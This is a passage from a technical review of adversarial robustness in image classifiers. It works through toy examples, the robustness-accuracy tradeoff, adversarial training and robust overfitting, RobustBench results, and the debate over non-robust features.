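A bound above 1 can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. The bound that Than and colleagues took from Kawaguchi and colleagues is above 1 for all 20 ImageNet networks, but its correlation with accuracy is −0.967, so more accurate networks nearly always have lower bounds. This ranking must come from terms other than robustness, including the training error, because $\varepsilon$ is 1 for every network. The bound also doesn't track the generalisation gap. The training errors inferred from the figures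 are 21.2% for ResNet18 V1 and 5.2% for ResNet152 V2, which makes their gaps about 9 and 12.5 points, so ResNet152 V2 has the larger gap despite its lower bound.

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, set up a contest for ranking networks by their generalisation gap. Contestants submitted a program that received a trained image network and its training images, but no test images, and returned a number meant to be larger for networks with larger gaps. A program could use noise stability for this by blurring or shifting the training images and counting the network's new mistakes, on the reasoning that a network that has memorised exact pictures should make more such mistakes.

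The organisers trained networks of a few standard designs in eight groups, and the last four groups decided the winners. Those four used small pictures of flowers, pets, clothing and, in the CIFAR-10 dataset, ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Within a group, the networks differed in settings such as depth and the number of images processed at a time. Nearly all the networks had close to 100% training accuracy, so the gap was almost the same as the test error. Two networks of the same design could both classify every training image correctly yet differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

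The organisers scored a program by comparing networks in pairs. One simple score, Kendall's rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If three networks have gaps of 5, 10 and 20 points and the program returns 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, two of the three pairs are in the right order, and the score is 1/3.

If deeper networks happened to have smaller gaps, a program that only counted layers would do well on a simple comparison of its ordering with the true one. The official ranking therefore used conditional mutual information, which measures how much the program's ordering reveals about the true ordering among networks that already share settings such as depth and learning rate. Without this grouping, a program that orders every pair correctly provides one bit of information per pair, and one that orders three pairs in four correctly provides only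 about 0.19. A program that orders every pair incorrectly also provides one bit per pair, because reversing its answers gives the true ordering.

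## Two small classifiers where the measurements disagree

For very simple classifiers, we can work out every measure by hand, including the exact error under attack. One of the two classifiers below has no generalisation gap and its answers barely change under noise, yet a small attack makes it wrong almost every time. The other memorises coin flips, so it is useless on new examples, but no small change to an input alters its answer.

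### Adding up 10,000 weak clues

Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 10,000 inputs. Each input is

$$x_i = 0.03\,y + z_i$$

where $z_i$ is a separate draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single input is almost worthless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The classifier adds up all the inputs and answers with the sign of the total. Call this the sum rule.

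For an example labelled +1, the 10,000 contributions of 0.03 give the total a mean of 300. The noise variances also add, so the total has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. The rule errs only if the total falls below zero, which is three standard deviations below the mean. The probability of this is $\Phi(-3)$, or about 0.135%, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below $t$. By symmetry, the error rate is the same for examples labelled −1.

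The developer fixes this rule before seeing any data, so its expected training error is also 0.135% and its expected generalisation gap is zero.

If a separate coin toss decides whether each input rises or falls by 0.06, the changes average zero and add $0.06^2=0.0036$ to the variance of each input. The total still averages 300, and its standard deviation rises from 100 to $\sqrt{10{,}036}$, or 100.18. The error rises to $\Phi(-300/100.18)$, about 0.137%, which adds one mistake in roughly 40,000 examples.

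An attacker who knows the label subtracts $0.06\,y$ from every input instead. For an example labelled +1, the average total drops from 300 to $300-600=-300$, while the standard deviation stays at 100. The error is now $\Phi(3)$, or about 99.865%.

The random and adversarial alterations both change every input by exactly 0.06, so they have the same infinity norm and the same Euclidean length, 6. The random changes partly cancel when added together, so their total is typically about $0.06\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=6$. The attacker's changes all push the sum in the same direction, so their total is $0.06\times10{,}000=600$. This factor of 100 is the $\sqrt d$ advantage already described for linear classifiers.

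A developer could hardly find this weakness by trying random changes. To cancel a total of 300, the coins would have to fall the wrong way on at least 7,500 of the 10,000 inputs, which has a chance of less than 1 in $10^{500}$. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the chance of a random alteration causing a mistake shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. Defences that use random noise to find vulnerable inputs may therefore need an impossible number of tries.

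### Whose label is right?

No rule can exceed 50% adversarial accuracy on these data. The attack gives examples labelled +1 the same distribution as unaltered examples labelled −1, and vice versa, so any rule is right on the attacked examples exactly as often as it is wrong on the unaltered ones. A program that always answers +1 reaches this limit.

It seems odd to call the rule's answer a mistake if nobody could tell the altered example from a genuine one with the other label. The answer counts as a mistake only because the definition of adversarial accuracy keeps the original label. People can check that the label still fits the photograph of the hog, but they have no way to check that here.

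The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) avoids the problem by counting an alteration as adversarial only if it changes the classifier's answer but not that of a ground-truth classifier. If the sum rule is itself the ground truth, it has no adversarial examples. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) proposes a separate limit on how far an alteration may move an input in the direction that distinguishes the classes. The attack on the sum rule moves the input entirely in that direction, so a tight limit would stop it.

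### One reliable input

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) adds one input to the same kind of data. This input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, so a rule that uses only this input is wrong 5% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't alter the sign of +1 or −1, so the rule's error stays at 5% under both the random changes and the attack. The rule makes 37 times as many mistakes as the sum rule on unaltered examples, but its adversarial accuracy is 95%, compared with 0.135% for the sum rule.

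The most accurate rule uses all the inputs. In this model, the reliable input multiplies the odds of one label by 19, which is as much evidence as 49 units of the total of the other 10,000 inputs, so the rule adds 49 times the reliable input to that total. Its error is 0.05%, but the attack raises the error to more than 99%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every accurate rule has this problem. Let $p$ be the reliable input's accuracy, here 0.95. Let $e_A$ be a rule's error on unaltered examples where the reliable input agrees with the label, and $e_D$ its error where they disagree. Its overall error is

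$$\delta = p\,e_A+(1-p)\,e_D$$

The attacker leaves the reliable input alone and makes the others look like the opposite class. An example whose reliable input agreed with its label then looks exactly like an example of the other class whose reliable input disagrees. The rule gets the attacked example right only when it would get that other example wrong, which has probability $e_D$. By the same argument, it gets the remaining attacked examples right with probability $e_A$, so

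$$\text{accuracy under this attack}=p\,e_D+(1-p)\,e_A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half. With $p=0.95$, adversarial accuracy is at most 19 times the ordinary error, so a rule with 99% ordinary accuracy has an adversarial accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

Ordinary training finds the vulnerable kind of rule. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine reaches more than 99% accuracy but less than 1% adversarial accuracy when the weak inputs are slightly stronger than these (0.04 instead of 0.03). Adversarial training makes it use only the reliable input. A weight of $w$ on a weak input moves the score towards the right answer by $0.04w$ on average, but the attacker can move it back by $0.08w$, so any weight on that input does more harm than good.

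They also tested a linear classifier on handwritten fives and sevens. Adversarial training raised its adversarial accuracy on test images from about 15% to about 75%, and it stopped using pixels that were only weakly related to the digit. Its ordinary test accuracy reportedly fell from 92.10% to 70.05%. The 70.05% figure is doubtful because ordinary accuracy can't be lower than adversarial accuracy on the same images.

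### More data or a different limit

In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the conflict remains however much data the developer has. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study normally distributed data where the attack is weaker than the signal. One rule can then be both accurate and resistant, but learning it takes more examples than learning a rule that is only accurate. A single training example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%, while resisting an attack of fixed size per input takes a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, whatever the learning method.

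The 10,000 weak inputs behave similarly. Suppose the developer doesn't know that they deserve equal weights and estimates each weight by averaging the input times the label over the training set. Reducing the test error to 3% takes about 700 examples, while reaching the same error under an attack of only 0.01 per input takes about 8,500. With 1,000 examples, the learned rule makes almost no training mistakes but has a test error of about 2%, so it also has a generalisation gap, unlike the fixed sum rule.

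The reliable input's advantage depends on how the limit is set. The next table uses the original strength of 0.03 and adds two tests, one with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on every input and one with the worst alteration of Euclidean length 2.

| Rule | Unaltered | Random ±0.06 | Worst change of up to 0.06 per input | Bell-curve noise | Worst change of Euclidean length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
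| Sum of weak inputs | 0.135% | 0.137% | 99.9% | 1.7% | 15.9% |
| Reliable input only | 5% | 5% | **5%** | 19.3% | 100% |
| Best combination | **0.05%** | **0.05%** | 99.5% | **1.2%** | **11.8%** |

Under the Euclidean limit, the attacker can apply the whole alteration to the reliable input and turn +1 into −1. Spreading the same length over 10,000 inputs changes each by only 0.02, which isn't enough to reverse most totals. The rule that relies on one input is therefore the least resistant of the three under this limit, although it is the most resistant under the other threat model.

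Robustness doesn't have to conflict with accuracy either. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, describe tiny pictures of a vertical or horizontal line, where the vertical ones are also slightly brighter. With four pixels and a brightness shift of 0.05 either way, a linear rule based on total brightness is always right, but an alteration of Euclidean length 0.1 can change its answer. A rule that multiplies pairs of pixels to recognise the line's direction is also always right, and changing its answer takes an alteration of about 0.71.

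They then trained five support vector machines to tell handwritten fours from fives. The last two columns of the table give the average length of the smallest alteration that changed a prediction and the average length of random noise that changed it 1% of the time. The researchers didn't measure the effect of noise on the last two models.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Smallest alteration | Random noise |
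|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.8% | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Quadratic | 0% | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| Cubic | 0% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 |
| Radial, wide | 0% | 1.1% | 0.16 | – |
| Radial, narrow | 0% | 0.5% | 0.32 | – |

The measures agree here. The smaller a model's generalisation gap, the larger the alteration it needed, and the noise figures for the first three models follow the same order. Fawzi and colleagues say the more flexible models capture the task better, which would improve all three measures at once. Five models on an easy task can't show how often that happens.

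### Memorised coin flips

The other hand-made classifier takes one number as input. The examples fall into 1,000 cells centred on 10, 20, 30 and so on, and every input lies within 1 of its cell's centre. Each example gets its label from a separate fair coin flip, even when it shares a cell with other examples. The training set has one example per cell. The classifier stores that example's label and gives it to every input nearer to that cell's centre than to any other.

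It gets every training example right, so its training error is 0%. The label of a new example is a fresh coin flip, so its test error is 50% and its generalisation gap is 50 percentage points. No classifier could have a lower expected test error on these data.

The nearest boundary between cells is 5 from each centre, so an alteration of less than 4 can't change a prediction. The test error is 50% without noise, with noise below that size and under attack. The classifier is therefore perfectly robust by Zhang and colleagues' local definition and by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' definition of noise robustness, since neither depends on the true label.

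Its adversarial accuracy on new examples is only 50%, because half of its stable answers are wrong. The average distances that Fawzi and colleagues measured in 2015 have the same limitation. They point out that earlier researchers had instead measured the distance to a wrong answer. Under that measure, an example the classifier already gets wrong has a distance of zero, which would halve this classifier's score.

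More training data would shrink the gap without making the predictions any more stable. With 101 training examples per cell and a majority vote, the classifier would get about 46% of its training examples wrong and still 50% of new ones. The gap would fall from 50 points to about 4, while an alteration of less than 4 would still change nothing. (Xu and Mannor's theorem allows for this, since its bound is above 1 with one training example per cell.)

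### How far the square root extends

The $\sqrt d$ advantage holds well beyond the sum rule. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compare the shortest alteration that changes a prediction with the distance needed to change it in a random direction. They also consider an attacker who can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$. For a linear classifier, this attacker needs an alteration about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, because $m$ random directions capture about $m/d$ of the squared length of the classifier's weights and the attacker can use only the captured part.

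Under the sum rule, an example with a total of 300 is a Euclidean distance of 3 from the boundary. In a random direction, the distance to the boundary is typically about 300. For an attacker who can combine 100 random directions, 1% of the number of dimensions, it is only about 30. A change can therefore be mostly random and still be fairly dangerous.

According to *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), the factor also stays of order $\sqrt d$ for typical linear classifiers under many norms other than the Euclidean norm.

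The 2016 theorem applies to a curved boundary only if it is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side at every point. For one random direction and 3,072 inputs, the ball's radius must be more than 15,000 times the distance from the example to the boundary. They couldn't measure this radius for real networks, but their estimates of the required alterations were accurate to within about 10% on average for the image networks they tested.

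### From errors under noise to nearby mistakes

If random noise so rarely finds what an attacker finds, it may seem strange that anyone would use one to predict the other. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that this works if the noise is much larger than the attack. Take an image $x$ that a linear classifier gets right, and add bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If the classifier errs on a share $q$ of the noisy copies, the Euclidean distance from $x$ to its nearest mistake is exactly

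$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses $\Phi$, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. The formula follows from the fact that only the part of the noise pointing straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single draw with standard deviation $\sigma$.

If a linear classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a picture at $\sigma=0.1$, the nearest mistake is 0.23 away from the original. Noise of this strength moves a small colour picture by about 5.5, which is 24 times as far. The classifier may therefore seem stable because it is right on 99% of very noisy copies, but a tiny alteration will fool it.

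The formula also fits the sum rule. For an example at distance 3 from the boundary, noise with a standard deviation of 1.29 causes errors 1% of the time, and $1.29\times2.33\approx3$. The coin-toss changes of 0.06 were uninformative because they were far too small to cause errors at a measurable rate.

For neural networks the formula is approximate, because their boundaries aren't flat. Ford and colleagues found that it was close for most test images, but the distance for a single image can differ a lot from the estimate. For one photograph of a panda, they used the formula to estimate a distance of 0.246 to the nearest mistake of a particular kind. They found one at 0.189, and a mistake of a different kind at 0.024.

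Their second argument doesn't need a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about bell-curve noise, implies that if a classifier errs on at least a share $q$ of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within a distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$ of an input it misclassifies. This result is strong, but it covers only the noisy copies. The clean image, where most attacks start, may be further from any misclassified input.

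Both arguments use Euclidean distance and assume that noise doesn't change the correct label. At very high noise, a picture may become unrecognisable, and errors on it would then provide little information about mistakes near the original.

The Euclidean distance matters most when the attack is limited in a different way. In the table of rules, the rule that uses only the reliable input does far better than the sum rule against changes of up to 0.06 per input, but far worse under bell-curve noise. Ford and colleagues found a real case with handwritten digits, where a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel correctly classified 78.2% of images with bell-curve noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. They attribute this to the network's decision boundary being far from flat, since earlier work indicates that the network had learned to round each pixel to black or white.

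## CIFAR-10 networks with and without adversarial training

Networks trained on photographs can produce the same disagreements between measurements as these hand-made classifiers. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture shows an aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. The ten classes are the same size, so a program that always gives the same answer is right 10% of the time.

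In the usual threat model, the attacker knows the network's weights and can raise or lower each of a picture's 3,072 colour values (red, green and blue for each pixel) by up to 8/255. That is eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files, or about 3% of the range, and people still recognise the picture easily.

Ordinary networks do badly under this attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports 95.3% accuracy on unaltered test images after ordinary training. The adversarial accuracy of such a network is typically close to zero, which is consistent with the review by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues.

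### Fitting a network to altered pictures

Adversarial training is the most common defence. It looks for the network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)$$

The attacker maximises the loss by searching for the most harmful alteration of each training picture while the weights stay fixed, and the developer minimises it by searching for weights that do well on the altered pictures. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The 0-1 loss wouldn't work because it stays constant until the network's answer changes, so it has no slope for the attacker to follow.

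Nobody can solve either part exactly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used a standard approximation:

1. Take 128 training pictures and start with a random change to each one, within the limit.
2. For every number in each picture, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every number by 2/255 in the harmful direction. If its total change now exceeds 8/255, pull it back to 8/255.
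4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels, and go on to the next 128.

Suppose the random start raises one number by 3/255, and raising it further always increases the network's loss. The change then grows to 5/255, 7/255 and 8/255, where it stays. This search, called projected gradient descent (PGD), needs ten extra passes through the network for each adjustment of the weights, so adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

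Adversarial training can fail if the attack used in training is too weak. Some developers save time by replacing the attack's ten small steps with a single large one. The network can then suddenly learn to resist only that single-step attack, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues encountered this with a step size of 10/255 and avoided it by reducing the step to 7/255. Developers can detect it without test images by running a stronger attack on the training set.

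### The more resistant network has the larger gap

Schmidt and colleagues began their 2018 paper with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy under attack was almost perfect on the training set but only 47% on test images, about 50 percentage points lower. They described the 47% as the best published result for CIFAR-10 at the time.

Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%. Schmidt and colleagues write that the "standard test error" is about 87%, but this must be a slip, because ordinary error can't exceed error under attack, which was 53%.

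The table sets this network beside a typical ordinary one. The figures for the ordinary network under attack are rough.

| Network | Ordinary test accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, training pictures | Adversarial accuracy, test pictures | Adversarial generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **95%** | near 0% | near 0% | **near 0 points** |
| Adversarially trained | 87% | 97% | **47%** | 50 points |

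The adversarial generalisation gap is adversarial accuracy on the training pictures minus adversarial accuracy on the test pictures. The ordinary network has almost no gap because attacks succeed on nearly every picture in both sets. A developer who took a small gap as a sign of robustness would therefore pick the network with almost no resistance to attacks. The ordinary generalisation gap would lead to the same choice, since it is about 5 points for the ordinary network, if that network fits its training set perfectly, and at least 10 for the adversarially trained one.

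Schmidt and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a failure of generalization from a limited training set". That describes the adversarially trained network well, since it resists attacks on its training pictures but often fails when new ones are attacked. It describes the ordinary network poorly, because attacks succeed even on the pictures that network was trained on.

The gap is not always large. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Schmidt and colleagues' network had only a small gap and an adversarial test accuracy of around 90%.

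### How many more examples resistance takes

Their theorem about normally distributed data gives one reason the gap can be so large. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and $d$ inputs. Input $i$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\theta_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which is a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner doesn't know the averages $\theta_i$, which come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If the constant in $\sigma$ is small enough, one training example is usually enough when there is no attack.

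Under an attack of up to $\varepsilon$ per input, there are constants $c$ and $c'$ such that

$$n\ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d\;\text{ is enough for 1\% error,}\qquad n\le c'\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\ln d}\;\text{ leaves an error of nearly 50\%}$$

The first part holds when $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/4 and not too close to zero. The second holds for every learning method. So doubling the attacker's limit roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so it doesn't give the number of pictures CIFAR-10 would need.

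The proof of the second part starts from the learner's best guess for each $\theta_i$. After $n$ examples, this guess is typically about $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$ in size, which is small when there are few examples. The largest of the $d$ guesses is bigger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{2\ln d}$. If even that one is below $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract the whole list of guesses from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Given what the learner knows, the two classes then look identical, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. One alteration per class works against every learning method, which may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

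Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs that are always +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to resist attacks. But a classifier that first rounds every input to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it usually needs only one example, even under attack. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples that networks trained on them needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pictures contain many intermediate shades.

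They also trained networks on subsets of several datasets. With SVHN, a collection of over 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before adversarial accuracy did. A developer who stopped collecting pictures at that point would have missed further gains in adversarial accuracy.

### When further training does harm

An epoch is one pass through the training set. In ordinary deep learning, developers often train for as many epochs as their computing resources allow, because test accuracy usually keeps improving or at least doesn't fall. In adversarial training, however, Rice and colleagues found that more epochs eventually reduce adversarial accuracy on test pictures while still improving it on the training pictures. They call this robust overfitting.

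Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 200 epochs, with the size of the weight adjustments reduced tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Error under attack reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first reduction, and then rose to 51.4%. With 10,000 test pictures, chance could explain a difference of one or two percentage points, but hardly one of eight. The table shows test errors at the epoch with the lowest error under attack and average test errors over the last five epochs.

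| Dataset | Limit | Adversarial error, best epoch | Adversarial error, end | Ordinary error, best epoch | Ordinary error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | **39.0%** | 45.6% | 10.2% | **10.0%** |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | **43.2%** | 51.4% | 13.9% | **13.4%** |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | **71.9%** | 78.6% | 47.3% | **45.9%** |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | **62.7%** | 85.5% | **37.0%** | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, ordinary error fell slightly while adversarial error rose by between six and nine points. A developer watching only ordinary test error would have seen modest progress. (CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. The ImageNet results fluctuated a lot from one epoch to the next.)

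The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues tried choosing the stopping epoch with 1,000 held-back training images instead of the test set. For a smaller network, the epoch chosen this way had an adversarial test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the epoch that did best on the test set.

This result cast doubt on some published progress. TRADES, a method that balances ordinary errors against adversarial ones, had achieved an adversarial error of 43.4%, which researchers considered a substantial improvement. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 42.3% with the same network design and attack. When Rice and colleagues trained a TRADES network to the end, its adversarial error rose to 50.6%. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage had come from the choice of epoch.

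Stopping training early worked better than penalising large weights and better than masking or blending parts of the training pictures. Larger networks had lower adversarial errors but still got worse late in training. The only addition that clearly beat early stopping alone was 500,000 extra pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier instead of by people. Combined with early stopping, these pictures reduced the smaller network's adversarial error to 40.2%.

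### Proposed causes

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists two experimentally supported explanations for robust overfitting: memorisation of training examples that the network can't classify robustly, and a sharp loss surface, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. Averaging the weights over many training steps helps somewhat, as does stopping early. *On robust overfitting* (2023) links the problem to the distribution of altered examples that adversarial training creates.

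Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network unlearns features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "car" and "truck". They help rule out the other eight classes, so the network learns to use them early in training. But the correct output for a picture of a car is 100% "car" and 0% "truck", and wheels also raise the score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on something only cars have, such as the curve of the roof. If an attacker then disturbs the roof in a new picture, the network has few other features by which to recognise the car.

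They measured this by comparing how much each internal feature contributed to the scores of different classes. Overlap between classes was greatest around epoch 108 of 200, when adversarial test accuracy peaked, and had fallen a lot by the end. The explanation also fits the observations that overfitting is worse at 8/255 than at 2/255 and is milder when a second network supplies softer labels, such as mostly "car" with some "truck". Wei and colleagues cite a case where softer labels raised adversarial accuracy from 41% to 48%.

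This evidence is suggestive but mostly correlational. A network that starts memorising individual pictures might lose its shared features as a side effect. Softer labels could also help simply by reducing the benefit of memorisation.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the formula used for adversarial training. The cross-entropy, like the hinge loss, is an upper bound on the number of mistakes, so the developer can limit mistakes by lowering it. The attacker tries to raise it, but raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee any mistakes. The paper proposes giving the attacker a separate objective that is closer to causing a mistake. It says in one passage that this "eliminates" robust overfitting and in another only that it "mitigates" it, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

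A theoretical result from More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, shows how fitting noisy labels creates an adversarial gap. It uses squared error, with labels that are numbers. Let $s^2$ be the variance in the labels that the inputs can't explain, $\hat R$ the ordinary training loss, $L$ the steepest slope of the model and $\rho$ the limit on the Euclidean length of an alteration. Then

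$$\text{adversarial gap}\;\ge\;s^2-\left(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\right)^2$$

Take $s^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.04$ and $L\rho=0.1$. An alteration can move the model's output by at most 0.1, so the adversarial training loss is at most $(0.2+0.1)^2=0.09$. No model can achieve a loss below 0.25 on new data, so the gap is at least 0.16.

Setting $\rho$ to zero in the same formula gives a lower bound of 0.21 on the ordinary gap. The guaranteed minimum is therefore larger for the ordinary gap than for the adversarial gap, whereas Schmidt and colleagues measured a larger adversarial gap. The formula also gives no useful bound when the inputs fully determine the labels. Noisy labels may contribute to robust overfitting, but this bound doesn't explain why resistance to attack generalises so much worse than ordinary accuracy.

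### Scores since 2018

RobustBench is a public ranking of networks by adversarial accuracy. It tests them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, a third searches for the smallest change to the picture that produces a wrong answer, and the fourth tries random square patches without using the network's weights. A picture counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

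*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench lists for the 8/255 limit. On average, they correctly classified 87.49% of unaltered test pictures and 53.44% of pictures under attack. The most resistant, a 2024 network by Amini and colleagues, scored 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack.

Networks have nevertheless improved considerably. A 2019 network trained with extra unlabelled pictures scores 59.53% on the same ranking, and a 2023 network trained with artificially generated pictures scores 70.69%. Schmidt and colleagues' 47% was measured against a weaker attack, so it isn't directly comparable.

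Recent papers don't always agree on which score is best. *Auto-ART* (2026) calls the 70.69% network state of the art, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson first. Some of the disagreement may come from papers using older copies of the ranking. The newest entry Bunzel found was from 2024, so RobustBench may also be missing better networks.

Each of these scores holds only for the perturbation limit used in the test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for a smaller network design with ten-step adversarial training. Adversarial accuracy was 46.95% at a limit of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. At 32/255 it was 11.48%, barely above the 10% that a network would score by always giving the same answer.

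### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces networks that are easy to fool because images contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny alteration can reverse. Ordinary training teaches a network to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

They define a feature as a function $g$ that turns an input into a number. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]$ is above zero, and robustly useful if this average stays above zero when an attacker alters each input to make $y\,g(x)$ as small as possible. Each of the 10,000 weak inputs in the sum rule is useful but not robustly useful, because an attack of 0.06 lowers its average from 0.03 to −0.03. The reliable input of Tsipras and colleagues is robustly useful, because the same attack only lowers its average from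 0.90 to 0.84.

To show that real pictures contain fragile but useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a picture of, say, a dog and chose a new label, "frog". They then used an ordinary network to find a small alteration that made the network classify the picture as a frog. The altered picture still looked like a dog, but it went into the new training set as a frog. They did this for every picture in the original training set, then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

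| How they chose the new labels | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| By a fixed rule for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The result for the fixed rule is more striking than its lower accuracy suggests, because under that rule every dog might be labelled "frog", and a network that learned what dogs look like would then misclassify the dogs in the test set as frogs. The network's correct answers must have come mainly from learning the alterations, which are invisible to a person.

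In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make a new version of each training picture. They took an unrelated picture and changed it until the network's last internal layer responded almost as it did to the original. The new pictures should therefore contain mostly features that the adversarially trained network uses. A network given ordinary training on these pictures had good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy but almost no resistance. Resistance therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

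The alterations may carry some visible information. Gabriel Goh found that a network could gain a small amount of test accuracy from visible features that leaked into the randomly relabelled set. This objection doesn't apply to the fixed-rule set, where visible features point to the wrong class.

Preetum Nakkiran showed that not all adversarial examples work this way. He built alterations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. These look like defects of the network, or "bugs". *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) reports his suggestion that such defects might come from limited data, overfitting or labelling errors. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds exist and claim only that fragile features are enough to keep ordinary networks vulnerable, which Nakkiran's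 examples don't contradict.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. If they were as useful as visible ones, a network should also be able to learn from them in other ways, for example without labels. They did poorly in these other kinds of learning, and also when researchers reused what a network had learned for a different task. This seriously weakens the case for calling them real properties of dogs and frogs, but it doesn't change the test accuracies in the table. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses the same question philosophically, asking when a pattern that predicts well counts as real.

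*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a different cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has internal units, so the features overlap and a change to one can disturb others. On that view, how the network stores features matters more than the pictures. The relabelling experiment is still strong evidence that the pictures matter too, since a new network could learn from the alterations and apply what it learned to unaltered pictures.

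### Whether accuracy has to suffer

If ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from fragile features, a network that avoids those features should be less accurate, and adversarially trained networks usually are. Bunzel compared each network on RobustBench with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. At 8/255, the adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. The leader's accuracy is 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary result of 99.5%, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes.

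These figures are only a rough measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 55 of the 96 networks he could match with an ordinary network of a different design, because nobody had published a result for the same design. About a quarter of the adversarially trained networks also had extra training data, which may hide some of the loss in accuracy.

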